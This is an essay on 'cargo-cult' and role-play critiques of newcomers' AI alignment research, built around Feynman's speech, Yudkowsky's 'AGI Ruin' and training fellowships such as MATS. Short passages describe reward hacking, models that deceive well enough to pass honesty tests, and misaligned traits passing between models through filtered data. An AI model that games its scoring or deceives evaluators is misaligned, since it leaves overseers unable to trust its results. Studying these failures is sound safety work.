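# Cargo-cult and role-play critiques of early-career alignment research

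## The charge and the setting in which it is made

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than the people who oversee them, pursue what their makers or users intend. Some researchers say that much of newcomers' work on this problem copies the outward form of successful safety research (the paper, the metric, the toy model, the benchmark) without the reasoning that made the original worth doing. The harshest name for this is "cargo-cult science", a phrase from a 1974 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman. A related complaint, directed more at the newcomers than at their papers, is that they are acting out the role of a researcher.

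Bad alignment research does not yet fail quickly and in public, partly because of the nature of the problem itself. Such a complaint would persuade few people in a field where bad work did.

### What counts as success in alignment

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that any superintelligence built by current methods would escape human control and cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a technical agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that is too long or too difficult for a person to check.

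Alignment researchers train models not to deceive or flatter users, devise ways to contain models that might misbehave, and study how neural networks compute their answers, which they call interpretability. Not everyone accepts all of this as work on the main problem. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen describes the core technical problem as designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people in every area) that does what humans would want it to do. A critic who defines the problem this narrowly will count fewer projects as progress on it.

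Progress is easier to measure in ordinary machine learning than in alignment research. Someone who builds a program to recognise objects in photographs sets aside several thousand labelled photographs, tests the program on them and counts the correct answers. Another laboratory can repeat the test in an afternoon. Because the program's purpose is to recognise objects, a higher count means, near enough, a better program.

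Alignment researchers worry most about systems more capable than people, but the usual way of correcting a model depends on a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argued that as models become superhuman, people will no longer be able to supervise them reliably. Honesty is also hard to test, because a model that deceived well enough would pass.

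Average-case scores can also mislead. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts these scores, by which mainstream AI researchers judge their work, with the standard in aircraft design, where engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The paper offers that figure as an analogy, not as a target anyone could compute for alignment, but simple arithmetic shows the size of the gap. Suppose a team gives a model 10,000 test prompts and sees no harmful answer. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000 is compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence. A model that handles a million requests a day could then fail 300 times a day, assuming, generously, that the test prompts resemble the real ones.

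Alignment researchers have things to measure, since they can often write a test for a known failing in an existing model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set AI agents to work on ten such failings, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result it closed. The agents' best method scored higher than ideas from experienced researchers, and it also held up in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. It remains unclear how much anyone can infer from a better score on such tests about the far more capable systems that worried the field's founders.

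### The newcomer's path in 2026

Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, describe the standard route for newcomers in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026): BlueDot, then ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS, then a junior research post. BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses online. ARENA is a few weeks of intensive programming in which participants build neural networks and study their internals. SPAR is part-time and remote, and assigns each participant to a mentor's project. MATS, the best known of the four, is similar to SPAR but full-time and in person.

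MATS (2026) offered its autumn 2026 cohort ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Each participant, or fellow, was to receive a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing and meals. Fellows in such an arrangement are limited more by time than by money, because they have only ten weeks to settle on a question, run the experiments and have something to show.

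The best early-career projects produce findings that other researchers take up. Fellows in Anthropic's programme, for example, studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a fondness for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student acquired the same fondness, though the data never mentioned owls, and the effect appeared only when the two models shared a base model. Misaligned behaviour passed to the student in the same way, even after the data was rigorously filtered.

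Most projects end in a short paper or a forum post. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research moves faster than peer review. Researchers therefore commonly release papers as preprints, before any journal or conference has vetted them. They then include the paper or post when applying for a job, a grant or a more selective programme.

Those applications take a lot of work. One candidate, who published a record as *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), spent 22 hours applying to MATS alone, 13 of them on forms for particular mentors, and did not get an offer. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows how much earlier work counts in selection. For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model graded applicants against written rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50 per cent of the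 total score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS then multiplied the research-skills part by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, according to how closely the applicant's experience matched the mentors' topics. An applicant with full marks for research in a distant subject therefore got 0.30 from that component, instead of the 0.50 they would have got for research in the mentor's own subject.

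MATS had 2,203 applications for that cohort. Of these, 804 reached mentor review, 189 made a mentor's ranked list, and 126 received offers, or about one in seventeen applicants. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship with 129 alumni from seven cohorts, typically accepts around 3 per cent. SPAR is larger. Kairos, which runs it, calls it the largest research training programme in the field, and Topaz, one of Kairos's directors, advertised more than 130 projects for SPAR's spring 2026 round.

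The figure in circulation for all the programmes together is 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Weronika Żurek gave it in spring 2026, in a review of the field's hiring needs, as the number expected to graduate that year, and others have since attributed it to her. Kairos and Constellation had published it earlier, in an April post arguing that the field already trains plenty of researchers but is short of people to manage them. They explain in a footnote that the figure is a projection, which draws on a separate analysis that combined public and private information with extrapolation from actual data up to late 2024.

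At least two of the twenty programmes listed in the footnote, GovAI and the IAPS fellowship, prepare people for policy work, so the number doing technical alignment projects must be lower. Kairos and Constellation also do not say whether a person who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn counts once or twice. Some double counting seems likely because their own standard route includes both, so it is safer to read the figure as a count of places than of people.

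Even heavily discounted, the number of people entering the field is large relative to the number already in it. Kairos and Constellation estimate the existing workforce at a few thousand researchers. Three years earlier, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. That is a narrower category, but the field has clearly grown.

Jobs have not kept pace. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations hire very selectively because they lack senior people to supervise juniors. The interviews also suggested that AI automation was raising the standard for human newcomers. There is little evidence on whether the programmes make people better researchers.

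### Where the charge appears, and under what names

Most of the argument takes place on three websites. LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, has long been the main meeting place for people worried about advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is its more technical sister site, where only approved members can post. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement trying to work out how to do the most good, whose donors have paid for much of the field. So much happens outside journals partly because, as the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe" until quite recently. As a result, newcomers publish their first results on the same sites where more experienced members complain about the quality of such work.

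The charge comes in two versions, one of which concerns the form of the work. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 note by Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic's interpretability team, is the clearest statement of this version. They describe some papers on interpretability and neighbouring subjects in which researchers define a metric, say that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it with great care. Olah and Jermyn call this "a kind of Cargo-Cult Science", because the weak point is whether the metric tracks the property at all, which careful measurement does not settle. They give an example from their own team's work.

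The other version of the charge concerns the researcher's conduct. Its best-known source is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that nearly all the people in AI safety have chosen problems on which they can "appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". He also describes people who remain bright-eyed beginners and "play out their role in the script" because they have not yet faced consequences for it. This claim about motive and habit is independent of the first version, since a sincere person can build a worthless metric and someone who mainly wants a job can happen upon a sound result.

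The labels are less settled than the complaints, and few writers clearly apply "cargo cult" to alignment work. Besides Olah and Jermyn's note, one example is a 2022 LessWrong post titled "Paper reading as a Cargo Cult". *AI-Doom* (2022) mentions that post for a different reason, as it regards belief in AI catastrophe as itself cult behaviour. This is an outsider's objection to the field's beliefs rather than to whether its experiments measure what they should.

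"Role-play" is an even looser term. Yudkowsky writes about roles and scripts but does not use the term, which is best read as a description of his complaint and similar ones. In AI, the word much more often refers to something unrelated, a language model taking on a character.

A third, related label is "streetlighting", from the old joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp-post because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth applies it to researchers who work on what is easy, whether or not the answer lies there, and illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, fresh from a computer science degree. Olah and Jermyn, however, do not single out any career stage, and Yudkowsky's verdict covers nearly the whole field, including senior people. Applying either of these last two complaints to beginners in particular would require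 some reason to think that beginners are more prone to the fault than the people who train them.

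## What Feynman meant by cargo-cult science

Feynman (1974) addressed *Cargo Cult Science* to new graduates of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), but he was criticizing established fields, chiefly education and psychology, rather than beginners. He complained that experts kept revising the methods for teaching reading while reading scores fell or hardly rose, and that criminologists had plenty of theory but had made no progress in reducing crime. People still called this work scientific, and he wanted to explain what it lacked.

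### The airstrip and what is missing from it

Feynman explained the term with a story about a "cargo cult" in the South Seas. During the war the islanders had seen aircraft land with "lots of good materials", and they wanted the landings to start again. They laid out something like a runway, lit fires along its sides and built a wooden hut for a man to sit in as the controller, with two pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bamboo rods for aerials, but no aircraft came. He used "cargo-cult science" to describe work that similarly copies the visible forms of investigation without getting the results.

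Feynman said that better-shaped headphones would not help. Cargo-cult science generally lacks "a kind of leaning over backwards", by which he meant scientists going out of their way to show how they might be wrong. This goes beyond ordinary honesty, since someone can say nothing false and still leave out the one fact that would change a reader's mind. It is mainly a matter of honesty with oneself. His first principle was that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool", and he thought a scientist who managed that needed only conventional honesty towards others. Someone can therefore be completely sincere and still do cargo-cult science in Feynman's sense.

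The airstrip is a rather poor illustration of Feynman's point. The islanders in the story are not hiding anything, and listing all their doubts about the runway would not have brought the aircraft. They lack knowledge of where the goods come from, and any means of getting them. The image therefore suggests a lack of understanding, while Feynman's explanation of it is about a lack of care. One researcher may understand a technique thoroughly but report only the runs that make it look good, while another may disclose every weakness of an experiment but have no idea why anyone should want the answer. Feynman's complaint is about the first. Critics who say that newcomers to alignment copy a form without the reasoning behind it are mostly talking about the second, so his authority does not automatically extend to their criticism.

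### Five tests from his examples

Feynman's examples imply five tests of research: whether the researchers report what could invalidate the result, rule out rival explanations, check that the theory fits something it was not built from, repeat the baseline before changing a condition, and publish the result whichever way it comes out.

Feynman used an advertisement to show how a true statement can mislead. The night before his speech, he had heard that Wesson Oil does not soak through food. That was true, but at a certain temperature no oil soaks through food, and at another temperature they all do. The advertisement implies that Wesson is better than its rivals without giving any reason to believe it. Feynman wanted scientists to supply such missing facts themselves, by reporting anything they know that might make an experiment invalid and, if they are proposing a theory, the facts that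 disagree with it.

Ruling out rival explanations can take more work than the original experiment. Feynman's example was a psychologist he called Young, who in 1937 built a long corridor with doors down both sides. Rats entered on one side, and the food was behind a door on the other. Young wanted to train them to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before. The corridor was so uniform that they should not have been able to recognise that door. Young painted the doors so that their textures matched exactly, used chemicals to change the smell after each run, and then covered the corridor in case the rats were steering by the lights and the layout of the laboratory, but they could still tell. He finally found that they were going by the sound of the floor as they ran over it, so he set the corridor in sand.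 The rats then had to learn the rule about the third door.

Feynman thought this was a first-class experiment because it revealed the clues the rats were really using, rather than the ones the experimenter assumed. Olah and Jermyn make a similar complaint about interpretability metrics. According to Feynman, later experimenters never referred to Young and went on running rats as before. Young had discovered what one must do to learn something about rats, though he had not learned anything about the rats themselves.

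Feynman's third test is that a finished theory should get something right besides the observations that suggested it, since it will naturally fit those. He gave no example, but Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a suitable one. In the 1920s the physicist Robert Millikan believed that heavy elements are created in the space between the stars and give off cosmic rays as they form. He and a colleague, Cameron, measured how the rays weakened with depth and fitted the curve, by eye, as a sum of three exponentials. That gave them six numbers to adjust, so they could have matched almost anything. They found precise agreement with the theory for oxygen, nitrogen, helium and silicon, although both the theory and the absorption formula they relied on were wrong. A prediction fixed before the next set of measurements would have been much harder to satisfy.

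The fourth test comes from a conversation at Cornell University. A psychology student told Feynman that other people had found that rats did A under circumstances X, and she wanted to test whether they still did A under circumstances Y. He told her to repeat X in her own laboratory first. Otherwise, if her rats behaved differently, she could not tell whether the cause was Y, her cages or the way she handled the animals. Her professor refused, saying that the experiment had already been done and repeating it would waste time. Feynman had heard of a similar case in physics, at the National Accelerator Laboratory, now Fermilab. A researcher there had run an experiment on heavy hydrogen and compared it with someone else's data on light hydrogen, taken on different apparatus. He could not get accelerator time to repeat the light hydrogen experiment himself because it would produce no new result.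 Feynman blamed the managers, who wanted new results to keep the money coming in.

Publishing a result whichever way it comes out guards against selection, as when a cigarette company announces that its brand is low in nicotine but doesn't mention the tars, or a politician publishes an expert's advice only when he likes it. But selection can begin before there is anything to publish, as Feynman's best-known example shows. Millikan measured the charge on the electron by watching oil drops fall, and his answer was slightly too low because he had the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later physicists' figures rose gradually from Millikan's until they reached the right one. When physicists got a number far above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake and found one, but they checked less carefully when the number was close to his. Even if every correction was legitimate, this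 uneven checking would leave the remaining results biased towards Millikan's.

Feynman's parapsychology example is about selecting people. The departing director of an institute that studied psychic powers had advised his colleagues to train only students who had shown they could get results, and not to waste time on those who scored at chance. Suppose 100 students with no psychic ability each guess 25 cards, and each card carries one of five symbols at random. They will average five correct guesses, but about five of the students will get nine or more, and the institute would train those five.

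It would also favour anyone prepared to cheat. According to Time's *The Psychic Scandal*, Walter Levy, the 26-year-old director of the Institute for Parapsychology in North Carolina, resigned that same summer after admitting that he falsified experiments. But not all parapsychologists were as complacent as Feynman made them sound. Psi Encyclopedia's *JB Rhine and the Replication Crisis in Research* quotes the institute's founder, Joseph Rhine, complaining in 1974 of "far too little 'will to repeat'" in his field.

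### Two passages that usually drop out

People who borrow the phrase seldom mention that Feynman made an allowance for hard subjects. He said that a great deal of the trouble in the fields he criticised came from "the difficulty of the subject and the inapplicability of the scientific method", and that carelessness was a further fault. A lack of results is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, because honest people working on a sufficiently hard problem will lack results too. Critics of alignment research generally agree that the problem is very hard, so to make Feynman's charge they have to point to a control that someone skipped or a doubt that someone kept back, rather than to slow progress.

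Feynman could make the allowance partly because he trusted other experimenters to repeat a piece of work and find out whether it was right. Alignment researchers cannot count on that for claims about systems that nobody has built yet.

The other neglected passage is about teaching. Feynman knew of no course that taught scientists how not to fool themselves. "We just hope you've caught on by osmosis," he told the graduates. If scientists learn the habit that way, a student who has spent only a few months near good researchers may well have picked up the visible parts of the work and little else, and some of the responsibility lies with teachers who never explained the rest. Feynman also treated integrity as partly a matter of working conditions. He ended by wishing the graduates a place to work where they would not be forced to give it up to keep their position or financial support.

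### The Melanesian record

The bamboo airport is at best a small part of what happened in the Pacific. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018), an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, describes social movements across Melanesia, the south-western Pacific islands that include New Guinea, Vanuatu and Fiji. Typically a prophet announced that ancestral spirits would bring cargo if people lived in harmony and took up new or revived rituals such as dancing, marching and raising flags. Cargo could mean tinned food and tools, but also salvation, respect or freedom from colonial rule.

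The movements also predate wartime airfields. By 1919, people around Vailala, in Papua, were expecting a ship to bring goods and the spirits of their dead relatives. In *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025), Shirriff reviewed reports from then until the 1970s and found that believers expected ships much more often than aircraft.

Some of Feynman's details had a basis in fact, though. Shirriff cites a 1971 magazine report of cult leaders hacking airstrips out of the rainforest, and a wartime patrol's description of a bamboo "wireless house", 42 feet across with a rope aerial, where villagers hoped to receive news of the return of Jesus. But he doubts the complete scene, with its runway, fires and control tower. He suspects it came from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 Italian documentary that ends with a bamboo aeroplane on a mountaintop and torches burning along the runway.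 The film-makers paid the islanders generously, and Shirriff thinks they staged the scene. A Los Angeles cinema showed the film two months before Feynman's speech, but Shirriff admits he cannot prove Feynman saw it.

Anthropologists object to the term itself as well as the inaccuracy. Lindstrom shows that it began as an insult. It first appeared in print in November 1945, when a colonial resident named Norris Mervyn Bird wrote to *Pacific Islands Monthly*, worried that missionaries' talk of equality was giving local people a sense of injustice. Many anthropologists later saw the movements as a response to that injustice, and some saw in them the beginnings of Melanesian nationalism. Paliau Maloat, who led one on the island of Manus, won a seat in Papua New Guinea's pre-independence parliament in 1968. On this view, his followers were organising, in religious terms, against people who treated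 them as inferiors, rather than failing to imitate an airport. One survey counted 185 movements, and critics of the term doubt that they had enough in common to share a name. Most anthropologists have now dropped it, although a few still defend it as useful for comparison.

Outside anthropology, the phrase has spread so widely that it no longer has a single meaning. Shirriff points out that programmers use "cargo-cult programming" to mean including code without knowing what it is for. Such a program often works, whereas the procedure in Feynman's version has no chance of working. Lindstrom, in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, calls the phrase "a useful literary cudgel" for bloggers.

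### Tracing the rats

Feynman gave no reference for Young's experiment, and for decades nobody could find one. Branwen recounts the search in *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*. The obvious candidate was Paul Thomas Young, a prominent psychologist at the University of Illinois who worked with rats, but nothing he published matches the story. In 2023 Frederic Bush, a reader of Branwen's website, found a 1935 textbook that describes the work of a graduate student named Quin Curtis. Curtis covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand, and his rats became substantially worse at their maze. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1936 under John Shepard, who spent decades studying what he called floor cues.

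So the experiment, or something very like it, was real, but Feynman probably got the name wrong. He also misdated his conversation with the Cornell student to "about 1935 or so", when he did not teach at Cornell until 1945.

Feynman was right that hardly anyone cited the work, but the explanation is less damning than his. Shepard was a perfectionist who kept thinking of more mazes to run, and for most of his career he published almost nothing on the subject beyond a one-page paper in 1929. When he offered a journal a full account in 1959, the editor rejected it on the grounds that psychologists had known about floor cues for years. By then mazes had also gone out of fashion. Asked whether the story supports Feynman's use of it, Branwen answers "Maybe". Psychologists did neglect a discovery that bore on their experiments, but very little had been published about it. Shepard took great care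 not to fool himself, but he failed to tell other people what he had found, which Feynman considered just as important.

### Tracing the oil drops

The evidence for Feynman's story about the electron is weaker. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists published values from 1913 to 1951. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's figure was 1.5920 ± 0.0030. The modern value is 1.6022, so his error was more than three times his stated margin. The next values listed are 1.5924 in 1928, 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931. This rise seems to fit Feynman's story, but it took three years, ended slightly above the modern value, and was due in large part to a new X-ray method. In 1936 two physicists using oil drops got 1.5850, which is lower than Millikan's figure. SciPython identifies only two experiments by other methods that appear tied to Millikan's value, and the error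 margin of one of them includes the modern value.

Physicists also acknowledged the discrepancy openly. A 1935 review article, quoted by DavePhD on Skeptics Stack Exchange, gives two rival values, Millikan's and the X-ray one, more than 7 parts in 1,000 apart. By that year physicists had also realised that the viscosity of air was the cause. Earlier, they had deferred too much to Millikan. In 1929 they generally took his value to be accurate to 1 part in 1,000, when it was wrong by about 6. Published values cannot settle whether anyone threw out high readings, and Feynman inferred that people did from a pattern that is mostly not there.

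The habit Feynman described is real, and Jeng gives better examples of it. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, the g-factor, which they expected to be 1. They got 1.02, but the correct value is about 2. Barnett, an American physicist, had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

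Jeng also describes a remedy. Fairbank's group, looking for free quarks, had measured charges very near the predicted one-third of an electron's charge, but the calculation was complicated enough to allow wishful adjustment. The group then added a random number to the raw data and did not look at the number until they had finished calculating. The new charges were 0.19 and 0.25, which fitted no major theory.

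Feynman told the graduates that physicists had learned these tricks and no longer had "that kind of a disease". He was too generous to his own profession. Jeng reproduces a graph of measurements of CP violation, a slight asymmetry in particle physics. The results from before 1973, the year before Feynman's speech, differ systematically from the later ones.

### What is left without the stories

The five tests do not depend on any of this history. A student who changes a condition without repeating the baseline cannot separate the effect of the change from the effect of her laboratory, whether or not Feynman remembered the conversation correctly. A theory that fits only the data it came from has not been tested, even if every physicist after Millikan behaved well. The tests concern what anyone can justifiably conclude from a result, and the anecdotes only illustrate them.

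Feynman's verdict on whole fields is much weaker without his anecdotes. He wanted his audience to believe that psychologists ignored good controls because they lacked a kind of integrity that physicists had acquired. But in the cases he chose, the psychologists had a more ordinary excuse and the physicists had a mixed record.

Gelman and Megan Higgs have argued against using the term "cargo-cult science" at all. In *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc*, Gelman observes that the islanders were detached from Western society, while many producers of junk science are well connected in universities and the media. A research fellow whose mentor works at a leading AI company also has access to expertise. If that fellow's project turns out to be empty, the explanation must lie in what the two of them did or in what the programme rewarded, and Feynman's image of a man with wooden headphones does not help to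 find it.

Feynman told his audience to give others all the information they would need to judge a claim, but he gave no source for his accounts of the islanders, Young's experiment or the gradual change in measured values of the electron's charge. The Cornell student's experiment was the only example for which he warned them that he did not remember the details.

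## Acting the part of a researcher

A critic can make Feynman's cargo-cult charge by pointing to a flaw in a paper, such as a missing control, without knowing anything about its author. The charge of role-play is about the author. People role-play research when they do what they have seen researchers do because it fits the part, and not because it serves a question they want answered. The charge concerns their attention as well as their motive, since they check their work against how such work usually looks instead of against the question.

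Almost all early-career researchers are motivated by both curiosity and career. A MATS fellow may badly want to know whether a model is lying and also badly want a job, and on most days both motives lead her to run the experiment and write it up. Occasionally they conflict. Suppose she trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it picks out lies with 92 per cent accuracy, but she then notices that the lies in her data are shorter than the true statements. The probe may be detecting length. To find out, she would have to rebuild the data and risk losing the result, but she can leave the data alone if she mainly wants to have done an interpretability project. It is fair to describe a researcher as role-playing if she would regularly leave such problems alone.

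Forum users also call this "LARPing", after live-action role-play, a game in which people dress up as characters and act out a story. The term isn't only applied to junior researchers. In 2026 a commenter on one MATS fellow's account of the programme used it when discussing staff at AI companies, and was glad that they seemed to be serious. The commenter also worried that people working at wartime intensity might find it hard to ask whether they were working on the right project.

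### Apprenticeship, streetlighting, fraud and safetywashing

People also learn a trade by copying. A student who reproduces a well-established result has no question of her own, and an observer would see only imitation. But if she is doing it to learn the technique, she is an apprentice, and she will soon find out whether she has learned it by comparing her numbers with the published ones.

Real cases are less clear. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Alex Turner lists concentrating on "catching up" to other thinkers among his mistakes of those four years. He wanted to be more like Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, well-known researchers who knew a lot about subjects such as physics and information theory. Turner concluded that social pressures of this kind had distracted him from his mission. A reader replied that most of it sounded like the ordinary way a student becomes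 an independent researcher. They could both be right, since the learning may have been worthwhile even if Turner did it partly to resemble the people he admired.

Streetlighting is a fault in the choice of problem, and someone who does it can still care a great deal about the answer. Suppose a fellow studies sycophancy because he can measure it and finish in ten weeks, and he believes his method will carry over to worse failings. If he is wrong, he chose the wrong problem, but he was still trying to learn something. Wentworth grants in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in the field probably have some such reason for their choice. People can also role-play without streetlighting. Someone who has heard that serious people work on the foundations of agency may fill a notebook with decision theory because that is what those people seem to do, with no idea what would count as a result.

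Fraud requires knowing the truth and hiding it, as Levy did when he falsified his experiments. In item 42 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky remarks that few organisations even realise they would look better with a "pretend plan" for surviving advanced AI. An organisation that wrote such a plan to impress donors, knowing it was hollow, would be committing something like fraud. If its staff wrote one because respectable organisations have plans, and never asked whether it would work, they would be role-playing. A harder case is a research fellow who runs an experiment eight times, gets the effect three times, and reports only those three because the papers he has read all have clean graphs. He may not realise he is hiding anything. He misleads his readers as badly as a cheat would, but a mentor could correct him by explaining the problem, which a cheat already understands.

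Safetywashing means doing or advertising safety work for the sake of appearance. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* compares it to greenwashing, as when the oil company Chevron spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. But Scholl also discusses hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that the signs do a little good on balance, and he is sure that earnest people put some of them up. Similarly, a fellow at an AI company who sincerely investigated a real but minor failing would not be playing a part, even if the company used the work to look careful.

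People who use the term "safetywashing" disagree about whether it requires intent. Some hold that money can bias a researcher's judgement without the researcher noticing, and on that view safetywashing differs from role-play mostly in whose reputation benefits. Safetywashing is also hard to detect because, as a commenter on *Beware safety washing* pointed out, nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is, whereas anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions.

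### Items 37 to 41 of "AGI Ruin"

Most of *AGI Ruin* gives technical reasons to expect disaster, but items 37 to 41 are about people. Yudkowsky begins with a life cycle he considers tolerable in most fields. An optimistic young scientist takes on a problem, ignores the cynical old veterans who say it is harder than it looks, fails repeatedly and becomes a cynical veteran too. A new field has no veterans to give that warning. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, for example, thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer.

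Yudkowsky thinks that alignment researchers cannot learn by failing, because the first major failure will kill everyone. He argues that if newcomers can predict that experience would make them more pessimistic, they should become more pessimistic now. Instead, in his view, they "play out their role in the script" and wait for experience to correct them, which will happen too late.

In this passage, Yudkowsky complains that newcomers follow a career script in which early optimism is forgivable, which is not quite the same as complaining that they imitate research. His reasoning is sound but limited. People who know their confidence will fall should lower it now, but a newcomer can know that most first ideas fail without knowing which idea to drop, and even a very pessimistic one can still copy other people's experiments.

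In item 38, Yudkowsky says he believes the field's real problems are out of reach, so the people who work in it anyway are nearly all there to work on problems where they can "appear to succeed" and publish. He also says that they cannot recognise real progress and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Selection alone could produce this, because if people who attempt the hardest problems get nowhere and leave, those who remain will be working on tractable ones, however sincerely. (Wentworth later developed this account more fully.) Yudkowsky's criticism involves role-play only when he adds a motive, asking why anyone who can publish and get funding would take on something more unpleasant at which they would fail. His suspicion is reasonable, but he gives no evidence about what any particular researcher wants.

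The next three items describe the kind of person Yudkowsky is looking for. He writes that he worked out the dangers with "the null string as input", programmer's shorthand for without being prompted, and he has little hope for people who waited for someone else to persuade them. He can't explain or teach this ability, though he suspects it has something to do with refusing to play out scripts. He doesn't think money can buy it either. He argues that offering famous geniuses $5 million each would fail because they made their names in fields where results quickly show who is right.

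He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading have better odds than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties. He would also have a little more hope if funders separated the job of promising large sums for good work once someone has produced it from the job of paying in advance people who might produce it later. But according to item 41, reading his list is not enough to make someone a core alignment researcher, who must be able to write it from scratch without prompting.

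Nobody who has entered the field since June 2022 can show that they meet this standard, because the list is public and there is no way to find out whether someone who has read it would have thought of its contents alone. A newcomer could still look for mistakes in it. Yudkowsky says it is bound to contain some, and he regards finding and fixing them as the same ability as writing the list. But somebody has to judge whether a supposed mistake is real, and he thinks the funders cannot tell good work from bad without his supervision. Someone who thought the matter through independently and decided that the difficulties lie elsewhere would also have worked without prompting, and might well fail the test.

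### Attire, and trying to try

Yudkowsky had explained more than a decade earlier how a sincere person might end up playing a part. *Science as Attire* (2007) begins with Storm, a character in the X-Men films whose mutation lets her throw lightning bolts. Natural selection could not produce the necessary organs and reflexes in one generation, so anyone who understands the theory of evolution knows that it rules Storm out. Yudkowsky complains of people who sneer at creationists but have no idea what the theory rules out. They say "because of evolution" as someone might put on a lab coat, to show which group they belong to. He suggests picking any scientific idea one is proud of believing and asking which future experiences it rules out.

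Suppose a research fellow ends her paper by saying that the result bears on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. Her mentor could ask what result would have made her leave that sentence out, and if she cannot think of one, she included it for show.

One commenter defended the people Yudkowsky was attacking, arguing that anyone who isn't going to study a science is right to trust it by default, because scientists have put men on the moon and cured diseases. Newcomers to alignment research also have to take a lot on trust in their first month, but the field has no comparable achievements to support that trust.

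In *Trying to Try* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people lower their standards without noticing when they set out to try to do something rather than to do it. Someone who sets out to flip a switch will choose the plan most likely to work, but if the goal is only to "try to flip" it, almost any plan will do. A person who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket. People slip into the easier goal because it is far easier to convince themselves that they have done their best than that they will succeed. "Working on alignment" is an especially tempting substitute for solving it, since success is remote and a newcomer can meet the easier standard by getting into a fellowship.

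Yudkowsky advises people to win or fail, and to forget about doing their best. Several commenters disagreed. One had tried to become both a historian and a mathematician, succeeded only at mathematics, and thought it would have been dumb to put every possible effort into history. Another tries things to learn from how they go wrong. Short projects suit that kind of trying. No fellow is going to solve alignment in ten weeks, so "win or fail" is useful advice only for a question small enough to answer in that time.

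### The reading group

*Paper reading as a Cargo Cult* (2022) criticises a way of studying alignment posts and papers that its writer used to practise. A group meets regularly, votes on a list of papers, and reads the winner. Members discuss anything they don't understand until they all say that they understand it or agree that the paper is unclear or wrong. Then they vote again. The writer sees some merit in the discussion but considers the rest an imitation of research. The writer finds voting particularly harmful because it favours whatever is already popular, and so steers people towards topics that most others are working on.

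According to the post, a discovery usually looks obvious to the person who makes it and strange to everyone else, because nobody else has thought hard about that combination of facts. Most of the laws of electromagnetism were already widely known when Maxwell noticed a slight inconsistency in them. He fixed it with a small extra term, and the corrected equations also explained classical optics. The writer therefore wants newcomers to start from what they know and ask how they would frame the alignment problem, and to practise on a simpler problem if no direction looks better than any other after five minutes of thought.

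The caveats weaken much of the criticism. An idea that seems obvious to the person who has it and strange to everyone else may be a delusion, and people who argue well are good at deluding themselves. Meeting to discuss research is good for people's mental health and helps them discard bad ideas. Sometimes a researcher does need to read a lot, as Einstein did when he realised that he needed differential geometry. The remaining objection is to reading in detail without a question in mind.

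People who meet to keep up with the literature, and would say so, are not imitating research. A reading group is acting a part only if its members believe that they have made progress on alignment by meeting. The post gives no evidence that members believe this, and it does not track what any group's members went on to do.

One commenter described how years of mostly undirected reading had proved useful, though it took a great many papers to find three that helped. In 2017 the commenter skimmed a popular paper on CycleGAN, a system that could turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. An obscure 2018 paper explained how to train such systems reliably, but the commenter found it only the next year, when a famous paper cited it, and then spent a day or two reproducing its results. In 2022 the commenter needed to turn one kind of medical scan into another. The public CycleGAN code was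 very unstable, but the code from the earlier reproduction worked with one addition.

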